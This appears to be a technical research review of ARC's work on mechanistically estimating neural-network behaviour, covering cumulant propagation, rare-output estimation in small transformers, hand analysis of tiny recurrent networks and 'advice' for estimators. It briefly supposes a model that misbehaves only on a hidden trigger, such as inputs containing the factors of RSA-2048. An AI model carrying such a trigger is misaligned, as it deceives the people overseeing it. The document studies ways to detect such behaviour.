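They compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as many operations per step. Each method ran for 256 steps at its best learning rate, 0.25 for ordinary training and 0.5 for training on estimates. Both students ended with a loss below 0.23, the average variance of an output, so both had learned something about the teacher. The student trained on estimates learned slightly less efficiently.

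Wu and colleagues offer two explanations: the student's weights drift away from random, and the estimate has a bias that, unlike a batch's random error, does not average out over the 256 steps.

Another possible cause is that, as the student learns, some of its neurons may come to resemble the teacher's, and covariance propagation underestimates the covariance of near-duplicates. Suppose each network had one hidden layer and the student were a perfect copy of the teacher, with squared output weights adding up to 1. The algorithm would put the covariance of each neuron and its copy at 0.25 instead of 0.341, so it would estimate the loss as 2 × (0.341 − 0.25), or about 0.18, when the true loss is zero. As a student neuron came close to matching its counterpart, the estimated loss would also fall only half as fast as the true loss.

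Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Save the student's weights throughout both training runs, and at each point compare the estimated loss and its gradient with those from millions of samples. If the errors grow in both runs, trained weights are harder to estimate, as Wu and colleagues suggest. If they grow only in the run that used the estimates, gradient descent is probably exploiting the estimator's mistakes. Random students with weights of the same size would serve as a control.
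- Repeat ordinary training with a batch that never changes, choosing its size so that its gradient starts out with the same error as the estimator's. If this student falls behind by a similar amount, an error that persists from step to step is enough to explain the gap.
- Replace the first term of the covariance series with the exact formula for a Gaussian pair. If the gap closes, near-duplicate neurons were the cause.
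- Use wider networks. The estimator's error on random networks shrinks with width, so a gap that remained at large widths would point to training. Wu and colleagues kept the teacher small because the student's task can become difficult when the teacher is much larger.

The gradient matters more than the loss in these tests, because an estimate of the loss that is always too high by the same amount has exactly the right gradient and would not harm training.

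### Estimating accuracy when sampling gives no gradient

Mechanistic distillation competes with sampling on a task that sampling handles well. Sampling fails, however, when the goal is to train a classifier directly for accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. Gabriel Wu studied this problem in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), a Harvard undergraduate thesis based mostly on work at ARC.

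Suppose x is a standard Gaussian and a classifier with weight b calls x positive when x > b. With b = 0.1, it is wrong for x between 0 and 0.1, so its accuracy is 96.0%. On a batch of 100 inputs, a tiny change in b will almost never change an answer, so the measured accuracy has a slope of zero and gradient descent can't use it. People therefore train on a substitute such as cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. An accuracy estimate computed from the Gaussian distribution of x does have a usable slope. It rises by about 0.4 percentage points when b falls by 0.01.

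A deduction-projection estimator works through a network one step at a time. It calculates how each step changes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, then approximates the result with another distribution of the same kind. Covariance propagation is an example. Gabriel Wu designed an estimator of this type for the accuracy of a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and reuses the same weights at each step. Training on the estimated accuracy often produced a more accurate network than training on cross-entropy. Wu calls this the first compelling case of such an estimator beating standard machine learning methods in practice.

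The estimator was designed for this kind of network and this objective, so the result supports the claim about tailored estimators more than the claim about unchanged algorithms. The result is also notable because ARC expects reused weights to make estimation harder. But the experiment compared two training objectives, so it does not show that the estimator measures accuracy more precisely than sampling does with equal compute. Sampling already works well for measuring the accuracy of a finished classifier.

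### Rare outputs of small language models

The trained networks closest to the ones ARC worries about are the language models in Wu and Hilton's study of rare outputs, which also appears in Gabriel Wu's thesis. These models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution, when the token was too rare to show up in an ordinary sample.

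One group of methods, activation extrapolation, runs the model on random inputs, fits a simple distribution to its activations or scores near the output, and calculates the probability of the rare token from the fit. The model outputs the token whenever its score exceeds that of every other token. If, for example, the token's score minus the highest other score averages −10, with a standard deviation of 2, a Gaussian fit gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that the difference is positive. A few thousand runs are enough to measure the mean and standard deviation, even though the model never outputs the token in those runs.

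The other group, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token likely, samples those more often, and corrects for the oversampling. Gabriel Wu describes it as a generalization of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. Both groups beat naive sampling given the same number of model runs, and importance sampling did best.

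The success of activation extrapolation shows that a simple distribution can be a useful approximation even in the tail of a trained transformer's outputs. But this is only indirect evidence about ARC's four claims, because these methods measure the activations by sampling and make a structural assumption only at the end of the network. Cumulant propagation makes one at every layer, so errors caused by training could build up.

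Wu and colleagues included similar methods in their rare-event test on random MLPs. Fitting a Gaussian to sampled values did about as well as calculating its mean and variance by cumulant propagation, so most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Adding a sampled third cumulant helped, but calculating it by propagation helped more, so the mechanistic method outperformed activation extrapolation on random networks.

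Nobody can yet combine the two rankings, because the test on random networks did not include importance sampling and the test on transformers did not include cumulant propagation. Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output, or at least come close. It would probably do badly on a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the tests on small transformers were not designed to include such triggers.

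## Tiny trained networks analysed by hand

Cumulant propagation and related methods run the same calculation on every network. Researchers at ARC and their collaborators have also tailored estimates to individual networks, which bears on the tailored-estimator claim. They tried to work out from the weights of very small trained networks how each one does its task, and to estimate its accuracy from that. They succeeded on recurrent networks with 10 and 32 weights, but not on one with 432.

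### The largest of ten numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list of whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives every number in the list a share of attention and mixes the numbers' contributions in those proportions. The researchers found the same simple algorithm in 151 models trained on lists of four. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, so the largest gets the most, and the model then copies whatever it attends to.

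They used this understanding to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy. Running a model on every possible input would also prove its accuracy, but for lists of ten that would take about 10²⁶ operations. Their best alternative takes about 270 million and proves that the average accuracy is at least 91.4%, when the true average is 99.88%. Alternatives that take about 8 million operations prove a lower bound of 67% at best.

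The bounds get looser because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it simplifies. If 100 errors of size 1 have unknown signs, they could add up to 100, though random signs would typically give a total of about 10. Gross and colleagues ran into an extreme case. The table of attention scores in their models is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. But when they simplified each of the matrices behind the table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, they could prove nothing useful about accuracy. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

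Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, made such an estimate for a model that reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64. The goal is to estimate the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

1. Fix the largest number in the list and the last one, since the model gives its answer at the last position. The weights then determine the distribution of the attention score for the largest number, and for a randomly chosen other number.
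2. Turn these scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of the different numbers as independent. Average over the last number.
3. Add up the contributions to the model's score for each possible answer, again treating them as independent.
4. Convert the scores into a probability for the correct answer, and average over the possible values of the largest number.

The estimator represents each distribution by the means of ten equally likely bins, rather than by cumulants. To combine two quantities, it computes the result for all 100 pairs of bins, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins. This assumes that the quantities are independent, which is not quite true. For example, attention weights must add up to 1, so when the largest number gets more attention, the others get less.

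For the trained model, the estimate was 99.992% and the true value was 99.990%. The estimate is far closer than any of the proved bounds, though Gross and colleagues bounded a slightly different quantity, the share of lists on which the model's top answer is correct. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the improvement to approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. However, the estimate comes with no guarantee, and here it was slightly too high.

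A blind guess of 100% would also be off by only 0.01 percentage points, so Wu's test on 100 noisy copies of the model is more informative. The estimates for these copies were about 2.5 points too high on average. Using more bins lowered them, which is on average the right direction.

Sampling 400 inputs would do at least as well, because a probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the standard error would be at most 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points. The estimator took about three seconds per model, and Wu did not compare it with sampling at equal compute. The result therefore shows that independence assumptions can give a good estimate for a trained network when someone chooses them to suit its algorithm, but it doesn't show that they beat sampling.

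### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate without explaining much. Someone could run the network on every input and report the average, for instance. ARC measures how much an explanation explains with a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 coincidence has 10. The first term counts, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation identifies but does not explain. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

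ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs and meet in a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of the inputs, and successively better explanations make this less surprising:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
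| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, one half has an AND wherever the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that each half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. The third row shows that a true observation can be almost useless by itself. This one takes 15 bits to state and saves barely more than that, but the final explanation depends on it.

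ARC also compares the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices that someone had to get right. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, so the search can stop. For a trained network, the amount of optimization is at most the number of bits in the weights. Gabriel Wu did not calculate the total for the largest-number estimator, but strongly suspected that it would exceed this limit.

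### The 10-parameter network

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The researchers have spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 2.0, the correct answer is position 2.

These networks are recurrent and read one number at a time. A network with d neurons starts with all of them at zero and updates them by

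hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A · hₜ + b · xₜ),

where xₜ is the next number, h is the list of activations, A is a d × d matrix and b is a list of d weights. After the last number, another matrix C turns the activations into one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. For sequences of n numbers, this takes d² + d + dn weights. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the quantity to estimate is the share of sequences on which the answer is right.

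The network with two neurons takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has 10 weights. Its task is to identify the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two, so the correct output is "first" when x₁ is larger and "second" when x₀ is larger. The network is wrong on about 1 input in 13,000.

To explain this, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that b is (+1, −1), without changing the output. After rescaling, each neuron inhibits itself with a strength of at most 1 and excites the other with a strength of at least 1. Neuron 1 pushes the output towards "first" and neuron 2 pushes it towards "second".

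Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, neuron 1 holds x₀ and neuron 2 holds 0. After the second step,

neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and neuron 2 = ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁),

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. There are three cases:

- If x₁ is above r·x₀, only neuron 1 is active and the network answers "first". This is right, because x₁ is larger than x₀.
- If x₁ is below p·x₀, only neuron 2 is active and the network answers "second". This is right too, because x₁ is smaller than x₀.
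- In between, both neurons are active and the stronger vote wins. The network switches its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, for two coefficients that can be calculated from the weights. It ought to switch where x₀ = x₁. The coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so it switches very nearly in the right place.

A negative x₀ gives three similar cases, so the plane of possible inputs splits into six pieces, and the difference between the two scores is linear on each. The network is always right on four pieces. On each of the other two, it is wrong only in a thin wedge between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where its answer switches. The two wedges together span an angle of about 1/2,048 radians. A pair of independent Gaussians is equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance of landing in a wedge is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

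The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate. It also shows how to build a network by hand that always gives the right answer. If every weight is +1 or −1, with the same signs as in the trained network, the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) puts the total surprise at around 40 bits. Checking the signs of the 10 weights accounts for 10 bits, and checking whether each of the 4 weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 adds another 4. Two coefficients agreeing to one part in 2,048 is an 11-bit coincidence, and this happens twice, which adds 22. ARC counts 4 more bits for comparing the coefficients on the other four pieces, although those comparisons follow from the checks on A. Almost no surprise is left once the explanation is known, because the calculation is nearly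 exact. ARC thinks training plausibly put in 40 bits of optimization, since it probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC therefore regards the network as fully understood.

### The 32-parameter network

Going through the linear pieces one by one works only for very small networks, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The method would soon take more compute than sampling. Its surprise would also exceed the number of bits in the weights, since each piece has to be checked separately.

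The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work of analysing it. The hand-built two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Flipping the signs of both inputs swaps the roles of the two neurons, so analysing three of the six pieces also gives the other three. In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, so each one that the analysis relies on saves compute but adds some error.

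The researchers estimated the network's accuracy in two ways, which use different symmetries and different amounts of compute. The estimates' average error on noisy copies of the network is roughly the same as that of sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network, built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

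### The 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten numbers to read, the third network is too complicated for this approach. ARC's researchers looked instead for neurons that compute something recognizable. After rescaling, they found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons, and that their updates are approximately

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

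Neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same gap, but with the maximum taken as if the previous number had never appeared. On the example sequence, the idealized neurons take these values:

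| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Running maximum | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the current input is 0.3, neuron 6 leaves out the preceding 1.2. The largest remaining number is 0.5, so the gap between it and the current input is 0.2. Neuron 1 extends the pattern by leaving out the number two steps back. These "leave-one-out" maximums help with this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest value.

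ARC's researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. But it has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it. The Alignment Research Center lists three obstacles to going further:

- The five neurons with a clear role are sparsely connected, but most of the other eleven are densely connected.
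- Most neurons in the trained network have no known counterpart in the hand-built one.
- The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate. The researchers did not deal with the errors, which become more significant for the more complex neurons.

The last obstacle matters most for an estimate. A rough account of how the network works may explain why its accuracy is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the accuracy is 95.3% rather than 99% because of details that the rough account leaves out.

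Sampling is also hard to beat on such a small network. One run takes about 5,800 operations, so a million operations allow about 170 runs, enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough and has posed it as a public challenge. It expects a solution to combine the search for recognizable neurons with the symmetry-based case analysis, mostly carried out by an algorithm.

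### Replies to the challenge

In the comments on ARC's post, a few readers tried to explain the rest of the network. Martin Keane, who got furthest, found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so the network uses almost all of them. As the network processes more of the sequence, its activations trace a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle along it into a position. A smaller shift in the activations, about a quarter as large, distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after.

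Keane also found that after a large input, the set of active neurons at each step is fairly predictable. If we know which neurons are active, we know whether each ReLU passes its input on or blocks it, so we can combine the remaining steps into a single matrix. There are 90 such matrices, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, which is far fewer than the number of linear pieces.

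One of Keane's observations suggests why this doesn't yet give an estimate. When Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. An estimate based only on the two largest would be close to 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. Testing the network on about 20 random inputs would give an estimate about as accurate. To match sampling with more inputs than that, the estimator has to predict how often the interference changes the answer.

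Another reader found that a formula based on the largest and second-largest values so far closely predicts the activations of four neurons. That reader had not examined ten of the other neurons or how the network tracks positions.

Jacob Hilton of ARC asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them on examples. Keane replied with code for the combined matrices but did not give an accuracy estimate. In mid-2026, Hilton wrote that he had seen no other work specifically on these networks in the previous six months. He called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to being solved, though his assessment excluded other ARC research that might eventually lead to a solution. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution.

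### Training, narrowness or reused weights

Nobody has matched sampling on the trained 432-parameter network with a mechanistic estimate. This doesn't show that training is the reason, because none of these analyses used cumulant propagation, and the network differs from ARC's wide random MLPs in several ways besides being trained.

The network is very narrow for its depth, since reading ten numbers is like passing through ten layers of width 16. Under Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth and width, raising K by one should reduce the error on a random network by a factor of 64 at width 256 with four layers, but by only 1.6 at width 16 with ten layers. If the conjecture extends to networks this small, higher orders would improve the accuracy of cumulant propagation only a little, even if the weights were random.

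Adding neurons would not solve the problem, because the network receives only one number at a time. After the first step, each of the 16 neurons holds a multiple of one of only two quantities, max(x₀, 0) or max(−x₀, 0), and the same would be true of 256 neurons. The sums at the next step are therefore far from Gaussian, whether or not the weights are trained. Kuang and Lin's networks, which have only three inputs, have a similar problem.

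Reusing the weights breaks the proof for random networks, but it is less clear whether it made the analysis by hand harder. ARC could estimate the accuracy of the 10- and 32-parameter networks, which also reuse their weights. In the largest network, reuse made the running maximum easier to analyse, since the same few weights explain what neurons 2 and 4 do at all ten steps.

Training contributes to the difficulty. The network's accuracy would be 10% if its answers had nothing to do with its inputs. The other 85 points come from a dependence between answers and inputs that training created, and an estimator has to account for it. Training probably also explains why the dense connections are such an obstacle. Dense connections help the estimate in a wide random network, but here each sum has only 16 activations to average over, and Keane's tests suggest that the network needs nearly all of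 them.

The transformers that find the largest number are also trained and narrow, but they have a single layer and read the whole list at once. Gabriel Wu's independence assumptions gave reasonable estimates for these transformers, so training does not by itself make such assumptions useless. But finding the largest number is easier than finding the position of the second-largest, and the transformers' algorithm was already well understood.

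A few control experiments could separate these causes, and ARC's post does not report any of them:

- Run covariance propagation on untrained recurrent networks with 16 neurons, and compare it with sampling at equal compute. If it already loses there, its failure on a trained one would say little about training.
- Train networks on the same task with a separate matrix for each step. If they are much easier to estimate, reused weights were a large part of the problem.
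- Train wide MLPs that read all ten numbers at once. These would be closer to ARC's random networks, though still with far fewer inputs than neurons.

The comparisons on trained networks would also need a rule about formulas fitted beforehand to other networks from the same training process. Hilton expects that these formulas would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat.

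## Giving the estimator a description of what was learned

It took ARC's researchers a great deal of work to analyse networks with at most 432 weights by hand, and nobody could do the same for a network with billions. ARC therefore wants a program to write a description of what the network learned during training and pass it to the estimator as advice. ARC has not decided what form the advice should take. Its proposals range from a short list of extra cumulants to a program that generates the weights.

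### Updating the advice at every training step

The Alignment Research Center's analogy with a proof by induction gives the plan its outline. Such a proof shows that a statement is true at the start, and that if it is true at one step it is also true at the next. Here the statement is that the estimator, with its advice, does at least as well as sampling:

- Base case: at initialization the weights are random and the advice is empty. The theorem of Wu and colleagues covers this case for wide networks.
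- Inductive step: suppose that after t training steps the advice πₜ is good enough for the weights θₜ. Gradient descent changes the weights to θₜ₊₁. An update rule must then turn πₜ into advice that is good enough for θₜ₊₁, using about as much compute as the training step did.

Small losses of accuracy can compound over a long training run. If each update made the estimator's mean squared error 0.01% larger, 100,000 updates would multiply it by about 22,000. The update rule would therefore have to keep correcting old advice as well as adding to it.

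In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer describes how developers would use the result. They would monitor training for new structure, convert that structure into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. ARC has not published an update rule for trained networks in general.

### Listing the cumulants that matter

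The smallest change to cumulant propagation would be to give it a list of cumulants to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* mentions two uses for such a list. It could specify which covariances to keep when the compute budget is too small for all of them, and it could include a few important third-order correlations.

List entries are short. At width 256, naming three neurons takes 24 bits, and a single entry of order 11 would capture the parity of ten inputs.

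A list works well if training makes a few cumulants large, but a single, very simple kind of learned structure can make nearly all of them large, and then a list doesn't help.

### A layer with one learned direction

Consider a first layer with 256 inputs, 256 neurons and the weight matrix

W = G + u vᵀ.

G is random, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/256. The learned part is u vᵀ. The vector v has length 1 and picks out a direction among the inputs, and the entries of u set how strongly each neuron responds to that direction. Let every entry of u be 1. For a standard Gaussian input x, neuron i then receives the sum

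zᵢ = gᵢ · x + s, with s = v · x,

where gᵢ is row i of G. All 256 neurons share the signal s, which is itself a standard Gaussian. The random parts gᵢ · x are nearly independent of s and of each other.

These sums are exactly Gaussian, so the trouble starts after the ReLU. For a fixed s, each neuron's average activation is m(s) = s·Φ(s) + φ(s), where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ(s) is its probability of falling below s. The neurons depend on each other almost entirely through s, so the joint cumulant of k different neurons is close to the k-th cumulant of m(s):

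| Number of different neurons | Typical joint cumulant, random weights | Joint cumulant with the shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.19 |

In a wider network the middle column shrinks, but the last column stays the same. The last column also continues to higher orders, because m(s) is not Gaussian and so has infinitely many nonzero cumulants. The layer has about 2.8 million trios of different neurons, and all of them have a third cumulant of about 0.23, so a list of the important third cumulants would be nearly as long as the full table of them.

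This damages the estimate even if the next layer is random. Suppose a neuron in that layer has weights of +1/16 on 136 of the activations and −1/16 on the other 120, which is an ordinary split for random signs. Its incoming sum has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. Covariance propagation gets both nearly right, but it then treats the sum as Gaussian and estimates the average after a ReLU as 0.686. In a wide network, the true average is 0.627. Sampling about 170 inputs would typically give an error of that size, but covariance propagation at this width uses as much compute as about 900 samples. The approximation is worse in the tail, where it gives the sum a 1 in 63,000 chance of exceeding 4, while the true chance is about 1 in 500.

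Raising K captures more of the dependence, but the omitted cumulants do not shrink as the network gets wider. The error therefore no longer falls with width, which was the basis of the method's advantage over sampling.

Now suppose the advice supplies u and v. The estimator can then proceed as follows:

1. Fix a value of s. The input is now s·v plus a random part perpendicular to v, which is still Gaussian. Each neuron receives a random sum plus a known constant, as in a random network with bias terms.
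2. Run cumulant propagation on that network. The neurons no longer share a varying signal, so their joint cumulants are back to the sizes in the middle column.
3. Repeat for a range of values of s, and average the results using the Gaussian density of s as the weight.

With 21 values of s between −5 and 5, this gives 0.627 for the average and 1 in 500 for the tail. It takes 21 times as much compute, but the error again shrinks as the network gets wider, so the extra compute is worthwhile in a wide enough network.

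Here u and v are the kind of advice the Alignment Research Center calls a structured weight distribution. W is a typical draw from a distribution in which the weight from input j to neuron i has mean uᵢvⱼ and variance 1/256, not from the distribution used at initialization. The layer is also equivalent to a random layer with one extra neuron that carries s. This fits a hope, which the Center calls somewhat speculative, that a learned network can be treated as a random instance of a more complex architecture.

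The description also compresses the weights. Without u and v, the entries of W seem to have twice the variance, so recording each one to a given precision takes half a bit more, or 32,768 extra bits for the whole matrix. Storing u and v at 16 bits per number takes only 8,192 bits.

The averaging would take much more computation with more learned directions. Two directions need 441 combinations of values, and five need about 4 million. Sampling the signals at random would avoid this growth, but it would violate ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Winer applies that rule even to samples from a distribution that the estimator has calculated mechanistically.

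### What one large gradient step does to the first layer

Theorists have found this random-plus-rank-one form in networks with one hidden layer. According to *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), one large step turns the initial first layer into

initial weights + Δ + a rank-one part.

The weights change this way because each neuron's gradient is the average, over the training examples, of the product of the target value, the neuron's output weight, the slope of its activation function, and the input. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 and averages one half at initialization. If we replace the slope by its average, every neuron moves along the same direction, by an amount proportional to its output weight. So v points along the average of the target times the input, and u is proportional to the output weights. The difference between the slope and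 its average produces Δ, which acts like noise that rescales the initial weights.

A program with access to this step could therefore extract u and v almost directly from the gradient. To a first approximation, neither depends on the initial first-layer weights, so G still looks random once we know u and v.

The learning rate determines how much this matters. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) shows that the first gradient is almost rank-one and carries information about the training labels, and that a large enough learning rate makes it stand out from the random weights. But that is not enough to learn a complicated function. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) notes that with p hidden neurons and a learning rate of order √p, the network still does no better than a linear method. It then analyses "giant" steps of order p, which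 allow feature learning, and extends the analysis to several steps.

In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) look at the activations instead of the weights. If the learning rate grows with the number of training examples, one gradient step adds several rank-one parts to the matrix of activations, each tied to a different polynomial feature. A single signal s can produce several of these features, such as s and s², so an estimator that fixes the value of s accounts for all of them.

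These theories cover one hidden layer and at most a few training steps, whereas ordinary training updates many layers over thousands of smaller steps. In a deeper layer, the shared signal would be a combination of activations, and the estimator would also have to estimate its distribution. The heavy-tailed spectra that Martin and Mahoney found also suggest that a few directions plus noise may describe only smaller or less trained networks well.

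### Networks with a trained output layer

ARC has tried to use advice on its partly trained networks, which have a wide random first layer and trained output weights. Let f(x) be the output neuron's weighted sum before the final activation function. The average output depends on the distribution of f(x), so the estimator needs its cumulants.

Each cumulant of f(x) is a sum of joint cumulants of the hidden activations, multiplied by output weights. With random output weights the high-order terms mostly cancel, but with the worst possible weights they reinforce each other. For many activation functions, the output weights of a very wide layer can bring f close to a product of four inputs, x₁x₂x₃x₄. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 78 and its sixth is 49,440, so an estimator that keeps only low-order cumulants discards the largest ones. A Gaussian with the same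 mean and variance has an average of 0.399 after a ReLU, nearly twice the true 0.203.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes f as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials in the inputs, which are uncorrelated when the inputs are Gaussian. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a table with d indices, each running from 1 to n₀. ARC calls these tables shin-tensors, after the Hebrew letter ש, and has a formula for the cumulants of f in terms of them.

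The quadratic case shows how the formula works. If f(x) = xᵀAx − tr(A) for a symmetric matrix A, then for k of 2 or more

k-th cumulant of f = 2ᵏ⁻¹ · (k − 1)! · tr(Aᵏ).

The trace multiplies k copies of A joined in a ring. Tables of higher degree have more indices, so their copies can join in many patterns, called tensor networks. The cumulant is a sum over all these patterns, and for a general f the sum has infinitely many terms.

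The estimator receives the tables as advice. ARC calculates that they fit within the allowed length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match. It also believes that a program could learn the tables alongside training. This is plausible because both f and the tables are linear in the output weights. When a gradient step changes those weights, the inductive step for this small family of networks is to compute the tables for the change and add them to the existing ones.

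Summing over the tensor networks is the unsolved part. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can use brute force. Otherwise it needs a fast way to evaluate the tensor networks and skip those that contribute almost nothing. ARC's test for skipping uses the operator norm, which measures how strongly a table can amplify its inputs. A tensor network can contribute substantially only if every table in it has a large operator norm, so the estimator can stop evaluating it after finding one table with a small norm.

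In the online discussion of *ARC progress update*, Winer said that ARC had begun to work on deeper MLPs and that many of the series in this area never strictly converge. ARC's published result on deeper MLPs covers only random weights, and ARC does not appear to have published a solution for trained output layers.

### Programs that generate the weights

A more general form of advice is a short program that produces the network's weights. *Competing with sampling* calls a network efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can construct it in time proportional to its length and then run it. ARC's proposal has two parts:

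1. Find an estimator that works without advice on every network that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For a compressible network, supply the compressed program as advice. The estimator checks that the program really generates the network, and then analyses the program instead.

The hope is that a method that works for random weights will also work for any weights nobody can compress. If some structure in the weights made the estimate wrong, describing that structure should make the weights shorter to write down, as writing down u and v did for the rank-one layer.

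The time limit excludes programs that are short but too slow to be useful. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights, but only by repeating the whole training run. Such a program gives an estimator no faster way to predict how AlphaZero plays. Winer suggests the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

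The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Its sophistication is, roughly, the length of the part of a description that captures structure and leaves out random detail. A million coin flips have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits but almost no sophistication, because "random" describes everything important about them. In the rank-one layer, u and v are the structure and G is the random detail, so a structured weight distribution is a kind of compression.

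ARC says that the compression proposal doesn't quite work as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network stores a string r, applies a one-way function to it, and uses the result y as its working weights. If someone tries about a million strings and keeps the first whose y starts with 20 zeros, then y has an obvious pattern but r looks random. The only short description of r is "the first string that works", and recovering r from it takes about a million attempts. ARC replies that the advice should compress y instead. This handles the example, but the advice must then sometimes describe quantities the network computes along the way, and ARC has not published a rule for choosing them.

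### Why good advice should exist

All three forms of advice rely on there being something to describe whenever the estimator goes wrong. ARC believes this because of the no-coincidence principle, a name it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Under this principle, if a simple calculation makes a true fact look wildly improbable, there should be a structural reason for the fact. Winer's examples of such facts include a random reversible circuit that returns every input unchanged, and a trained network whose average output is many standard deviations from the estimate that works for random networks. David Matolcsi, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, calls the principle the cornerstone of ARC's research and finds it dubious, though "at least somewhat plausibly true".

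ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so, and the chance that none do is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

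The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, accepts some reasonably short advice for every circuit with the rare property, and accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of this conjecture implies much stronger ones.

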